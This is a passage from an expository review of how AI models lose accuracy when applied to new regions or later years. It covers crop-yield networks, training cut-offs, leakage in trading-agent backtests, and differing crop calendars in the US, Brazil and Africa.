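R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the test counties' mean yield for every county. A negative R² means the model did worse than predicting that mean.

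Suppose three counties harvest 40, 50 and 60 bushels of soybeans per acre. The mean is 50, and the squared differences from it add up to 200. A model that predicts 60, 70 and 80 ranks the counties correctly but is 20 bushels too high for each one. Its squared errors add up to 1,200, so R² = 1 − 1,200/200 = −5. A model could fail in this way if it learned a typical yield in one region and applied it in another.

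But a wrong typical yield can't be the whole explanation. In many of the tests, the correlation between predicted and actual yields was also negative, meaning the networks tended to predict higher yields for counties that had lower ones. Shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. Unless these correlations were close enough to zero to be chance, the networks must sometimes have learned a relation between weather and yield that didn't hold in the new region.

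A negative R² means that predictions were less accurate than using the region's mean yield for every county. This is less serious than it might seem, because nobody knows that mean until after the harvest. The same prediction errors also give a lower R² in regions where yields vary little from county to county. A network tested on a new region in 2022 was also being tested on a new year.

The table shows GNN-RNN's root-mean-square error for soybeans in 2022, in bushels per acre, when it was trained on the test region itself and when it was trained on the Heartland, the region around Iowa and Illinois. Both columns are for the same year, so the increase in error reflects the change of region.

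| Test region | Trained on the same region | Trained on the Heartland | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Great Plains | 7.11 | 7.73 | 9% |
| Northern Crescent | 7.25 | 8.57 | 18% |
| Southern Seaboard | 7.96 | 11.50 | 44% |
| Mississippi Portal | 6.09 | 8.88 | 46% |
| Eastern Uplands | 5.46 | 8.39 | 54% |
| Prairie Gateway | 11.71 | 19.30 | 65% |

A network's error depends heavily on the region it was trained on. In the Eastern Uplands, a network trained on the Mississippi Portal had an error of 17.22, about three times that of the network trained locally. But local training isn't always best. For corn in the same region, a network trained on the Northern Crescent had a smaller error than the local one (22.29 against 26.69).

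Chakravarty also trained the networks on three regions at once and tested them on a fourth. The error was 1% to 59% higher than with local training. The largest increase was for GNN-RNN on soybeans in the Heartland, where the error rose from 6.15 to 9.75. On the same test, MMST-ViT's error rose by 14%, from 10.18 to 11.63. GNN-RNN was still more accurate, so a small relative loss isn't a good reason to choose a model.

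The Prairie Gateway, which runs from Nebraska to Texas, was the hardest region to predict. Chakravarty's most interesting explanation is irrigation. Many farmers there irrigate their crops, but neither network received data on this. A network trained on rain-fed fields would predict a smaller harvest after a dry summer, but irrigated fields might still do well. This is a concept shift caused by a hidden variable, since the same weather leads to a different yield.

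Chakravarty didn't test this explanation by adding irrigation data, and there are other possible explanations, including sparse and noisy yield records. Some of the difficulty also comes from the region itself, because even the locally trained network had a larger error there than in any other region.

A drop in accuracy in Brazil is weak evidence that a model absorbed an American crop calendar from its training text, because a model trained on no text could also do badly there if it had learned how weather affects yield from American fields. Giving it accurate Brazilian weather data would not correct that relation.

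### What transfers to a new region

The accuracy lost in a new region can't be summarized as a single percentage, because some parts of a task transfer better than others. Procedures and geometry transfer best, if the model receives the local inputs. Finding the nearest road works much the same way in Beijing as in Los Angeles, and averaging a satellite measurement over a field should work the same way in Mato Grosso as in Iowa. The area test suggests that even geometry can fail to transfer if the model receives a poor representation of it.

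A model has to recall or look up local facts, such as planting dates, because it can't derive them from a procedure. Supplying a Wikipedia page or a time zone produces large gains in accuracy, which suggests that looking up such facts is often enough.

Local relationships between inputs and outcomes are harder to supply. How much a dry month reduces the soybean harvest depends on irrigation, soil and crop variety, and weather stations don't measure this effect. An agent with every measurement for a Brazilian field could still need evidence from similar fields to estimate the yield from them.

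## How much accuracy is lost in later years?

A later year may be an easier test than a new country, because a familiar farm keeps its soil and usual planting dates from one year to the next. The AgriWorld scores fit this, since all three systems lost less accuracy in 2023 than in Brazil. Other evidence is mixed, with accuracy often falling on later material but sometimes rising. Some of the falls may exaggerate the loss, because the model had already read about the earlier events and so scored too high on them.

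### Models trained on a single year

Commercial models learn from many years of text at once, which makes the effect of age hard to isolate. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch, each on one year of web text. They used three public collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. Every model had the same design, 411 million weights and the same amount of training text. They then tested each model on text from every year in its collection.

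They measured the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Write L(s,t) for the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t. Some years' text is easier to predict than others', so the team subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

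Suppose the 2015 model has a loss of 3.1 on text from 2020 and the 2020 model has a loss of 3.0. The excess loss is 0.1. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the older model typically gave the right fragment a probability about 10% lower than the newer model did.

In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as they got further apart. It was also larger when the test text came from after the training year than when it came from the same number of years before. A likely reason is that text from 2020 discusses the events of 2015, but not the other way round. Models are used after their training year, so their users face the larger loss.

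This is the cleanest evidence that a model's age hurts its performance, since the models differ only in the year of their training text. But that text changed for reasons other than events in the world. In 2017 Common Crawl, the organisation that collects the pages, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the data at least doubled. The share of text that looks AI-generated has also risen since late 2022. The results measure excess loss rather than accuracy, so we can't use them to work out how many more questions an older model would get wrong.

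In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to identify the type of programming flaw behind a security vulnerability. Accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities was 2.63 points higher on average when the training examples came from the latest year than when the same number came from all earlier years.

### Later questions are sometimes easier

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without tools, on two sets of dated questions. In SCIDOCA, the model is given a paragraph from a scientific article with its citations removed and must identify the papers that belong there. StreamingQA contains questions about news from 2007 to 2020. Both versions did worse on more recent articles in SCIDOCA but better on more recent news in StreamingQA.

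The team didn't test why the trends differ, but the way the questions were built suggests reasons. All the StreamingQA questions are years older than the model, so its training data probably covered the answers. Far more online text also covers the news of 2019 than the news of 2008. In SCIDOCA, the model chooses from all the papers the article cites. Scientific articles have tended to cite more papers over time, so the later questions probably offer more wrong options. If so, the decline is only weak evidence that the model's knowledge is out of date.

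Recently published texts can be about old subjects. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the models of the time predicted BBC news less well the later it was published, but their performance on new Wikipedia articles stayed flat. In a sample of the texts, GPT-4o classified about 92% of the BBC texts as concerning recent events and about 98% of the Wikipedia texts as concerning history. Scientific papers became much easier to predict around March 2024, which the team attributes to people writing more like ChatGPT. A new year, like a new region, should have little effect on accuracy when an agent follows a fixed procedure, but may have more when it predicts a harvest.

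Scores predict later accuracy less well as they age, whether accuracy is rising or falling. Thomas and colleagues ran 19 configurations of open models on 12 dated tests and tried to predict each model's score for the following year. Predictions based only on the latest year's score had an error about a third smaller than predictions based on the average of all earlier years.

### Questions from the daily news

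*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) presents Daily Oracle, a test that measures accuracy directly, although on models from 2024 and earlier. A language model reads each day's news articles and writes questions that someone could have asked before the articles appeared. One question is about the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone as of May 2024. The published results cover eight models and 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024.

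When the models had no access to articles, their average accuracy on true/false questions fell from 64.68% at the start of the period to 50.74% at the end, a relative drop of 22%. On multiple-choice questions, it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a relative drop of 11%.

Correcting for guessing widens the difference between the two formats. Guessing gets half of the true/false questions right, so the models fell from 14.7 points above chance to 0.7 points above it, losing 95% of their advantage. On the four-option multiple-choice questions, they lost about 20% of their advantage. The true/false loss is exaggerated because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral 8x7B, which often refused, scored 36% in 2024, well below chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 64%.

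If the training cut-off caused the decline, accuracy should hold steady before it and fall afterwards. The table shows the average yearly change in accuracy for the five models with a known cut-off.

| Model | Cut-off | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple-choice, before | Multiple-choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77% | −12.41% | −6.26% | −11.78% |
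| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83% | −1.96% | −4.23% | −18.54% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33% | −3.43% | +0.14% | −0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −1.95% | −6.50% | −2.21% | −1.25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.41% | −3.68% | −4.46% | −4.07% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cut-off in six of the ten comparisons, and it was already falling before the cut-off in nine. Dai and colleagues suggest that training text contains too little about the last months before a cut-off.

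The questions might also have become harder. GPT-3.5 offers a rough check because its training data ended in September 2021, before any of the years compared here. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 44.4% in 2022 to 43.1% in 2024. Over the same two years, GPT-4 fell from 66.8% to 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 74.3% to 61.8%. Harder questions therefore seem to explain little of the stronger models' loss. The check isn't conclusive, because a weak model may pick whichever option sounds most plausible and so be unaffected by changes that lower a stronger model's accuracy.

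Dai and colleagues then gave the models up to five news articles from before each event. This generally raised accuracy, but it still declined on questions about later years, and outdated articles sometimes made Llama 3 8B perform worse. When the models instead received the article each question was based on, accuracy approached 90%, yet most models still did somewhat worse on later questions. The team concludes that the models' internal representation of language and events had gone out of date. Another possible explanation is that when the models misread an article, they could still answer older questions from memory but not newer ones.

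The published results stop in December 2024, and none of the eight models is current. ForecastBench and FutureX, two of the newer tests that *OracleProto* (2026) lists, use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have access to the answers when it makes its forecast.

### Five trading agents in 2021 and 2024

The most direct evidence for agents comes from finance, where developers usually test a trading agent by simulating trades on past market data. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agents, all running on GPT-4o, in two such simulations using American stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index. The first covered April to September 2021, before GPT-4o's training cut-off of October 2023, and the second covered July to December 2024, after the cut-off. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.79% and 13.35%.

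The team reported each agent's total return and its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of the returns. Their decay rate is the relative drop between 2021 and 2024. They give exact figures for some of the rates and only the overall range for the others.

| Agent | Decay in total return | Decay in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 71.85% | between 51% and 62% |
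| FinCon | between 50% and 72% | 62.23% |
| FinAgent | between 50% and 72% | between 51% and 62% |
| QuantAgent | between 50% and 72% | 51.48% |
| TradingAgents | 50.18% | 55.68% |

Every agent lost between half and three-quarters of its return, even though all of them could read market data from the period they were trading in. These losses are smaller than the collapse to zero that Li and colleagues describe. The comparison covers only one six-month period on each side of the cut-off.

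### A changed world or a lost answer

A score can fall after the cut-off because of concept shift, which means the world has changed and the old answer is now wrong and misleads anyone who relies on it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports a test of eight models on questions about legislation that required an up-to-date verdict. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the models often gave the outdated answer because older literature dominated their training text.

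Leakage could explain the drop instead. If the earlier score was partly recall, it overstated the model's skill, and the drop measures how large that overstatement was.

Li and colleagues favour leakage as the explanation and support it with two further tests. They altered the agents' inputs for dates between January 2022 and June 2023, for example by removing an important event or replacing prices with a random series. After these changes, 82% of FinMem's predictions and 69% of TradingAgents' stayed the same. They also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about market history from the same months, and average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events.

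These results show that the models know a good deal of market history, but not that this knowledge produced the 2021 profits. An agent that tends to buy regardless of what it reads would also leave most of its predictions unchanged when its inputs were altered. Repeating the altered-input test on dates after the cut-off would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that was equally unresponsive there could not be relying on recalled outcomes.

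Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that comparing a model's scores before and after its cut-off can't by itself establish leakage. A model knows more about the circumstances of an event shortly after its cut-off than about those of an event a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without leakage. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. None of the models could have memorised the answers, yet four did significantly worse on the later half of the questions.

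Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial memory is worth. Suppose that an honest forecast gives an event a probability of h, and that recall pulls the forecast part of the way, w, towards the true outcome Y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × Y

Recall shrinks the squared error from (h − Y)² to (1 − w)² × (h − Y)². If the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened, the squared error is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the squared error falls to 0.09, a quarter of its original size. The benefit is largest when the outcome was surprising, so recall would help most with an unusual harvest and hardly at all with an ordinary one.

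To test this, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's documents stated how the questions turned out. The copy trained on the outcomes made smaller errors, and its advantage grew with the number of documents per question, from about 0.01 in squared error for one document to 0.063 for 64. It had no advantage on questions without such documents.

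Zhang and Stadie looked for a sudden change at the cut-off in commercial models, because memorised outcomes stop at that date while background knowledge should fade gradually. They found no significant jump when they compared four models with others that had later cut-offs. A more closely matched comparison showed a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cut-off. The tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so they may have missed smaller amounts of leakage.

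Profit Mirage can't use this method, because its two periods lie more than two years before the cut-off and nine months after it.

### Hiding the names and dates

Researchers can also try to prevent recall by removing the clues that trigger it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, did this in KTD-FIN, a simulation of trading in 300 large Chinese stocks. The agent sees only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The simulation can replace stock names with labels such as "asset_0006", calendar dates with day numbers, or both. When the agent calls a tool, the simulation translates the labels back, then hides the real names in the tool's reply.

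Models might still be able to identify the stock from the numbers alone. To check, the team gave ten leading models 200 masked samples and asked them to identify the stock and the date. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

Hiding the names changed the reasons the agent gave. With real names, Step-3.5-Flash, the model used for this comparison, called one company a liquor leader and cited a price jump on a particular October day, neither of which was in its data. With masked names and equivalent figures, it wrote only about recent returns and volatility. Profits changed little. The table gives the model's median return over trading windows of about two months.

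| What the agent could use | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only a list of stocks | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A prepared table of market figures | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Six research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When the agent saw only masked labels, it held cash, so its trades in the unmasked version must have come from its parametric knowledge of the companies. Those trades lost money. An agent can know that a company leads its industry without knowing next month's share price. In the other two settings, masking raised the median return in one and lowered it in the other, by less than 0.3 points each time. All of these results come from one model, and they pool windows from April 2024 to April 2026.

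Researchers could separate the two explanations for a drop by applying KTD-FIN's masking to an earlier and a later period. If accuracy still fell with the names hidden, that would point to a change in the market. Zhu and colleagues haven't published that comparison.

Their analysis of where returns come from does expose a weakness in Profit Mirage. They split each agent's return into the parts due to the overall market, the types of stock the agent held (for example, volatile stocks or recent winners) and its picks of individual stocks. From January 2024 to April 2026, Qwen3.6-Plus gained 70.3%, of which 41.8 points came from the market, 29.2 from the types of stock and −0.7 from its picks. Nine of the ten models tested lost money on their picks. Different types of stock can do well in two periods with the same market return, so the agents in Profit Mirage could have earned less in 2024 even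 if they had recalled nothing in 2021.

### Months before and after each model's cut-off

In *MemTrial*, Wu, Cai and Wang (2026) compared returns before and after the cut-off and also measured recall. MemTrial is an investment agent that tests whether its saved notes on past decisions are useful. The more informative results here come from a version without notes. Each month from May 2020 to March 2026, this version divided a portfolio among five types of asset, such as shares and bonds. The team compared its risk-adjusted returns with those of a fixed rule that splits the money equally.

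Recall was measured by giving each model only a date and asking for the following month's returns. The table shows the correlation between recalled and actual returns before the cut-off, where 1 means perfect recall and 0 means none. The last two columns show the plain agent's advantage over equal spreading, in percentage points a month.

| Model | Cut-off | Recall before cut-off | Advantage before | Advantage after |
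|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | 0.21 | +0.082 | −0.082 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | June 2024 | 0.10 | −0.018 | −0.078 |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.22 | +0.157 | −0.059 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 0.40 | +0.047 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 0.63 | +0.008 | −0.069 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.27 | +0.040 | +0.079 |

Five of the six models did worse after their cut-offs, where recall almost vanished, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.09. Leakage alone doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the models that recalled more didn't have a larger advantage before their cut-offs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no advantage despite having by far the best recall, while GPT-5 mini had the largest advantage with mediocre recall.

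Wu and colleagues then hid every date from two of the models. If the agents had been looking up the outcome by date, their earlier advantage should have disappeared, but it remained at 0.127 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.136 for GPT-5 mini. The team suggests that the models may have recognised the period from the pattern of returns, or that their usual preferences may have happened to suit the markets of 2020–2024. KTD-FIN's identification test makes recognition look unlikely, although a few broad asset types during the 2020 recovery may be easier to recognise than a single Chinese stock.

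The measured drop in accuracy may be due to chance. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference between the two periods had a p-value of 0.36, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time. The agreement among five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because their later periods mostly cover the same months.

A study of economic forecasting also found recall without a clear benefit. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked seven open models whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% in a given quarter, telling them only the date. Comparison models, trained only on text from before a fixed date, also did better than chance in some cases. One whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, where guessing scores 0.5, probably because it associated certain dates with growth. Six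 of the seven open models still scored significantly higher than models that couldn't have known the outcome.

Arunkumar and colleagues next used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to forecast growth. The forecast error changed by only a few percent when the models might already have read the outcome. With 50 quarters of data, the test couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 9% to 13%, so the team can't rule out a modest benefit from memory.

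### How often trading studies check for recall

Few developers of trading agents report enough to show whether recall could have affected their results. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between 2022 and 2026. To meet the review's standard, a study had to identify the exact model and show that its training ended before each test period, or use some other control, such as a model trained only on older text.

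The standard applied to 16 of the studies. None met it in full, five reported something relevant, and eleven reported nothing. Xu and colleagues chose the studies to represent different designs, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. A missing report doesn't mean that leakage occurred. But the eleven include the original papers on FinMem, FinAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents. These are four of the five agents whose returns fell by half or more in Profit Mirage.

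## Why would a model apply one region's farming calendar to another?

The accuracy scores so far don't show what kind of mistake the models made. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the text-only model put Brazilian harvests in October because it had learned American crop calendars. Whether this is plausible depends on how much the two countries' calendars differ and how a model could apply one country's calendar to the other.

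### Soybeans and maize in the US and Brazil

A crop calendar gives a range of dates, because farmers in the same state don't all plant in the same week. The US Department of Agriculture counts planting or harvesting as beginning when farmers have done about 5% of the work and as ending at about 95% (*Field Crops Usual Planting and Harvesting Dates*, 2010). The table gives approximate months for the main crops.

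| Crop and place | Planting | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans, Iowa and Illinois | Late April to early June | Late September to October |
| Soybeans, Mato Grosso | Late September to November | January to March |
| Soybeans, Rio Grande do Sul | October to December | March to May |
| Maize, Iowa and Illinois | April to May | September to November |
| Maize, Brazil's second crop | January to March | June to August |

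The United States and Brazil are at very different points in the farming year at any one time. By 12 April 2026, farmers had planted only 4% of the maize in Illinois and 1% in Iowa, according to USDA's *Crop Progress* (2026). *Monitoramento das Condições das Lavouras* (2026), a bulletin from Brazil's national crop agency, Conab, reports that about a week later second-crop maize was already growing in the state of Minas Gerais and farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, in the far south, were harvesting.

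The contrast is just as strong in June. USDA's *Crop Progress* (2024) reports that farmers had planted 93% of the maize in Illinois and 98% in Iowa by 9 June 2024. At the same point in 2026, Brazilian farmers had finished harvesting soybeans and were starting to harvest the second maize crop, according to Conab's *Acompanhamento da Safra brasileira de grãos* (2026).

Brazil's second maize crop has no equivalent in the Midwest. Farmers sow it right after harvesting soybeans, often in the same fields. In January 2026, the *Boletim de Monitoramento dos Cultivos de Verão* (2026) reported that sowing in Mato Grosso was speeding up as the soybean harvest advanced. The second crop is also larger than the first, at about 88 million tonnes compared with 24.8 million, according to Conab figures for 2022 that the regional newspaper Diário do Noroeste reported.

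A model can't convert the Midwestern calendar to Brazil's just by adding six months. That would put the soybean harvest in late March and April, which is right for Rio Grande do Sul but too late for most of Mato Grosso. The same shift would put the maize harvest between March and May, which suits Brazil's first crop but misses the second crop, the source of most of the country's maize.

Even a question that names the state can be ambiguous. Conab's *Calendário de Plantio e Colheita de Grãos no Brasil* (2022) describes a farm year that runs from September to August and can include up to three grain crops. It lists Bahia under the first, second and third maize crops, so a question about the maize harvest there has several right answers unless it specifies which of the three crops.

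Even the right calendar describes only a typical year. Illinois farmers had planted 16% of their maize by 27 April 2025, compared with a five-year average of 26%, according to AgriNews' *Illinois crop progress for week ending April 27* (2025). Weather may therefore explain an error of a week or two, but an error of several months suggests that the model used the wrong calendar.

### Seasons that cross the new year, and countries with more than one

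In Malawi, the rains last from about November to April. Farmers sow maize when the rains begin and harvest it around April or May, so the 2023 harvest came from seed sown in 2022. Farmers in Mato Grosso also sowed in 2022 the soybeans they harvested in early 2023.

Agents that write code can make this mistake, as can models that answer from memory. A program that adds up rainfall from January to December 2023 would suit maize in Iowa. In Malawi it would combine the end of one season with the start of the next and leave out the rain that fell in late 2022, when the crop harvested in 2023 was young. The code would run without an error message, and the rainfall records could all be correct.

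Researchers who combine weather and farm data have to account for differences in growing seasons before they calculate seasonal weather measures. *Privacy Protection, Measurement Error, and the Integration of Remote Sensing* (Michler, Josephson and colleagues, 2022) matched daily weather records to household surveys from six African countries, including Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. The researchers defined a growing season for each country, based on recommendations from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and then calculated measures such as the season's average daily rainfall.

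Assigning one season to each country can still be too coarse. According to Conab, farmers in southern Nigeria sow maize in March and April, and those in the north sow it in May and June. Southern Uganda has two rainy seasons a year, which allow two crops, while much of the north has one longer season. A model that has learned Uganda's most common calendar perfectly could still give a northern farmer the wrong month, which is the same error as applying Iowa's calendar to Brazil.

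### How a mixture of regions produces the wrong month

Suppose someone asks a text-only model when farmers in Brazil harvest maize. If the model made no use of the word "Brazil", its probability for each month would be an average over regions, as in the earlier example of Iowa and Mato Grosso:

P(month | crop) = Σ P(region) × P(month | crop, region)

Here P(region) is the region's share of the training text about the crop, and Σ means adding the results for all regions. The next table uses invented figures to compare a model before and after developers fine-tune it on American farms only. Fine-tuning moves the model's answers in the same direction as a larger American share would, though it doesn't change the original training text.

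| Region | Weight before fine-tuning | Weight after | Chance of an October harvest | Chance of a July harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Midwest | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Brazil | 30% | 4% | 0% | 50% |
| Malawi | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Before fine-tuning, the probability of October is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 and the probability of July is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. A model that always outputs its most probable answer will therefore output October every time. Brazil supplies 30% of the text, but the model gets every question about Brazil wrong. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.57 for October and 0.02 for July.

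Real models do make some use of place names. Let s be the weight that the model gives to the calendar of the place in the question, with the rest going to the general mixture. For a question about Brazil,

P(July) = s × 0.50 + (1 − s) × 0.15

P(October) = (1 − s) × 0.36

With s = 0.4, July gets 0.29 and October 0.22 before fine-tuning, so the model correctly answers July. With the weights after fine-tuning, July gets 0.21 and October 0.34, so it wrongly answers October, even though its information about Brazil and its sensitivity to the place name are unchanged. To answer July, the model needs s to be above about 0.30 before fine-tuning and above about 0.52 afterwards.

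Fine-tuning on data from one country may make a model rely less on place names. If every example comes from American farms with much the same calendar, the place name doesn't help predict the harvest month, so the model doesn't learn to use it. Ordinary web pages may have a similar but smaller effect. A page written for farmers in Iowa can give October as the harvest month without mentioning Iowa, because its readers know where they live.

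The calculation shows how a model could make the mistake that Zhang and colleagues suspected, but not that theirs made it. Fine-tuning might change a model's answers about American farms without changing its answers about Brazil. The AgriWorld paper doesn't break down its errors. A breakdown would help test the suspicion, because a model that didn't know the Brazilian calendar should spread its wrong answers over more months than one that applied the American calendar.

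### A satellite model that saw fields out of season

The closest controlled test comes from *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated a version of Prithvi, a satellite-image model that NASA and IBM developed. This version takes three images of the same area from different dates and assigns each point to one of 13 classes, such as maize, soybeans, forest or open water. It needs several dates because crops that look alike in one image often turn green and ripen at different times.

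NASA and IBM trained the underlying model on images from around the world, but the version in the test learned to label crops from about 5,000 American samples. The underlying model can also accept locations and dates. The developers left these inputs blank when they fine-tuned it on crops, and Kolluru and colleagues left them blank too, so s was zero in the calculation above.

The team ran the model without further training at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its maps with official or established ones. They then merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with fallow land, and sorghum with "other". The table shows the average accuracy with the original 13 classes and with the merged 10. The last column gives macro-F1 for the original classes, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each class equally, so a rare class affects the score as much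 as a widespread one.

| Region | Sites | Accuracy, 13 classes | Accuracy, 10 classes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Canada did worse than South America, so when Kolluru and colleagues describe accuracy as falling with distance from the American training data, they can't mean distance on a map. Merging the classes removes nearly all of the difference between the US and both South America and Canada. Merging can only raise accuracy, since it turns some errors into correct answers, but the gain was just 2 points in the US and 19 in Canada. Much of the loss in South America and Canada therefore came from confusing a few similar classes. The macro-F1 scores show, however, that the model did much worse on the less common classes everywhere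 outside the US.

These results mix the effects of place and season, so the team ran a second test at eight of the sites. They kept the place and year the same and changed only the image dates, using one set from the local growing season and one from outside it. The table shows five of the sites and the average for all eight. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its chosen class.

| Site | Accuracy in season | Accuracy out of season | Confidence in season | Confidence out of season |
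|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% | 10% | 78% | 57% |
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% | 36% | 85% | 76% |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% | 43% | 75% | 62% |
| Comana, Romania | 43% | 19% | 62% | 61% |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| Average of all eight | 63% | 36% | 68% | 61% |

Accuracy fell by 27 points on average, while confidence fell by only 7. The model's confidence was a good guide to how often it was right in season, but close to useless out of season.

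Scores for crop classes fell most, to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while classes such as water and built-up land kept 66% to 93% of theirs. This difference is consistent with the dates being the cause, since a maize field's appearance changes much more between March and July than a lake's does.

The model also gave wrong labels confidently instead of leaving doubtful areas blank or spreading its guesses evenly. At Kearney, it assigned 39% of the area to the "other" class with an average confidence of 77%, and essentially all of those labels were wrong. Across the eight sites, it mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each out-of-season scene with a confidence of at least 50%.

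A different measure of uncertainty increased at all eight sites, which would have given users a warning that the ordinary confidence score did not. To calculate it, the team ran the model 20 times with random parts of its final stage switched off and measured how widely the combined predictions were spread over the classes.

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that mismatched seasons caused a substantial part of the decline across continents. In the second test, a mismatch lowered accuracy by an average of 27 points, slightly more than the 24-point gap between the US and Europe. A mismatch can therefore cause a loss that large, but the test doesn't show that it caused the European gap. Most of the European images were taken between spring and autumn, much like the American ones, and the Romanian site reached only 43% even in season. To measure the calendar's contribution, the team would have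 to choose better dates for all nine European sites and see how much accuracy recovered.

The main lesson for language models is that a model can learn one country's seasons from pictures of its fields, without any text that names a month, and then confidently mislabel other fields. The analogy is limited because Prithvi wasn't given the location or date of the images, whereas a question to a language model usually names the place.

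### Seasons in photographs and months in a circle

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are also poor at judging the season. In *TimeSpot*, Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) asked them when and where 1,455 ground-level photographs from 80 countries were taken. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, named the right season for 65.8% of the photographs, compared with 86.6% for people with degrees in geology or geography. It named the exact month slightly more often than these experts did, at 48.2% against 46.1%.

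Mixing up the hemispheres can explain only a minority of the season errors. o4-mini got the season wrong for about 500 photographs, but only 137 of the photographs came from the southern hemisphere. Even if it had failed on every southern photograph, about 360 of its errors would have been on northern ones.

A northern bias might also affect the month a model names rather than the season. A model could recognise summer in a photograph from Chile and then name July because it associates summer with July. It would score a point for the season and lose one for the month. Measuring how often this happened would require separate scores for the two hemispheres.

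Research on the internals of language models suggests how they might store the link between months and seasons. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) found that the points for calendar dates form a circle, with December next to January. They also found that models use such structures. Disturbing the part of the representation that held the structure made the models less accurate on questions about time, while equal disturbances elsewhere had almost no effect.

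One task gives three people's birthdays and asks which person was born in spring. It doesn't mention a place, so it has a single right answer only if everyone agrees on when spring is. A model can reasonably assume that spring means March to May, since most people live in the northern hemisphere, but that assumption is wrong when the question names a country in the southern hemisphere.

A model that had overcome its northern bias could still get some Brazilian harvests wrong. It could easily learn to change hemisphere by moving half a turn around a circle of months, but this is the same six-month rule that gives the wrong month for soybeans in Mato Grosso and for most of Brazil's maize.

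The three possibilities are easy to tell apart because they lead to different answers to the same question. If the question is when soybeans are harvested in Mato Grosso, a model that applied the American calendar would answer October, one that shifted that calendar by six months would answer April, and one that had learned the local calendar would answer February. Researchers could ask a text-only model this question repeatedly, changing only the place name each time, and count how often it gives each kind of answer.

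## Why does a model predict an average year when the year is unusual?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the text-only model scored low in 2023 because it relied on historical averages and so missed that year's unusual losses. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year can't do better than predict the average. Missing an unusual year is a different error from putting Brazil's soybean harvest in October, which comes from using another place's calendar.

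### The best guess without information about the year

Meteorologists call the long-run average for a place and time of year its climatology, and a year's departure from that average an anomaly. Let Y be the yield in a year picked at random, μ the long-run mean and σ the standard deviation, which measures how far yields typically fall from the mean. A forecaster who can't tell one year from another has to give the same figure, c, every time. The average squared error is then

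E[(Y − c)²] = σ² + (μ − c)²

where E means the average over all years. The forecast affects only the second term, which is smallest when c = μ. The best guess is therefore the mean, and the typical error that remains is σ.

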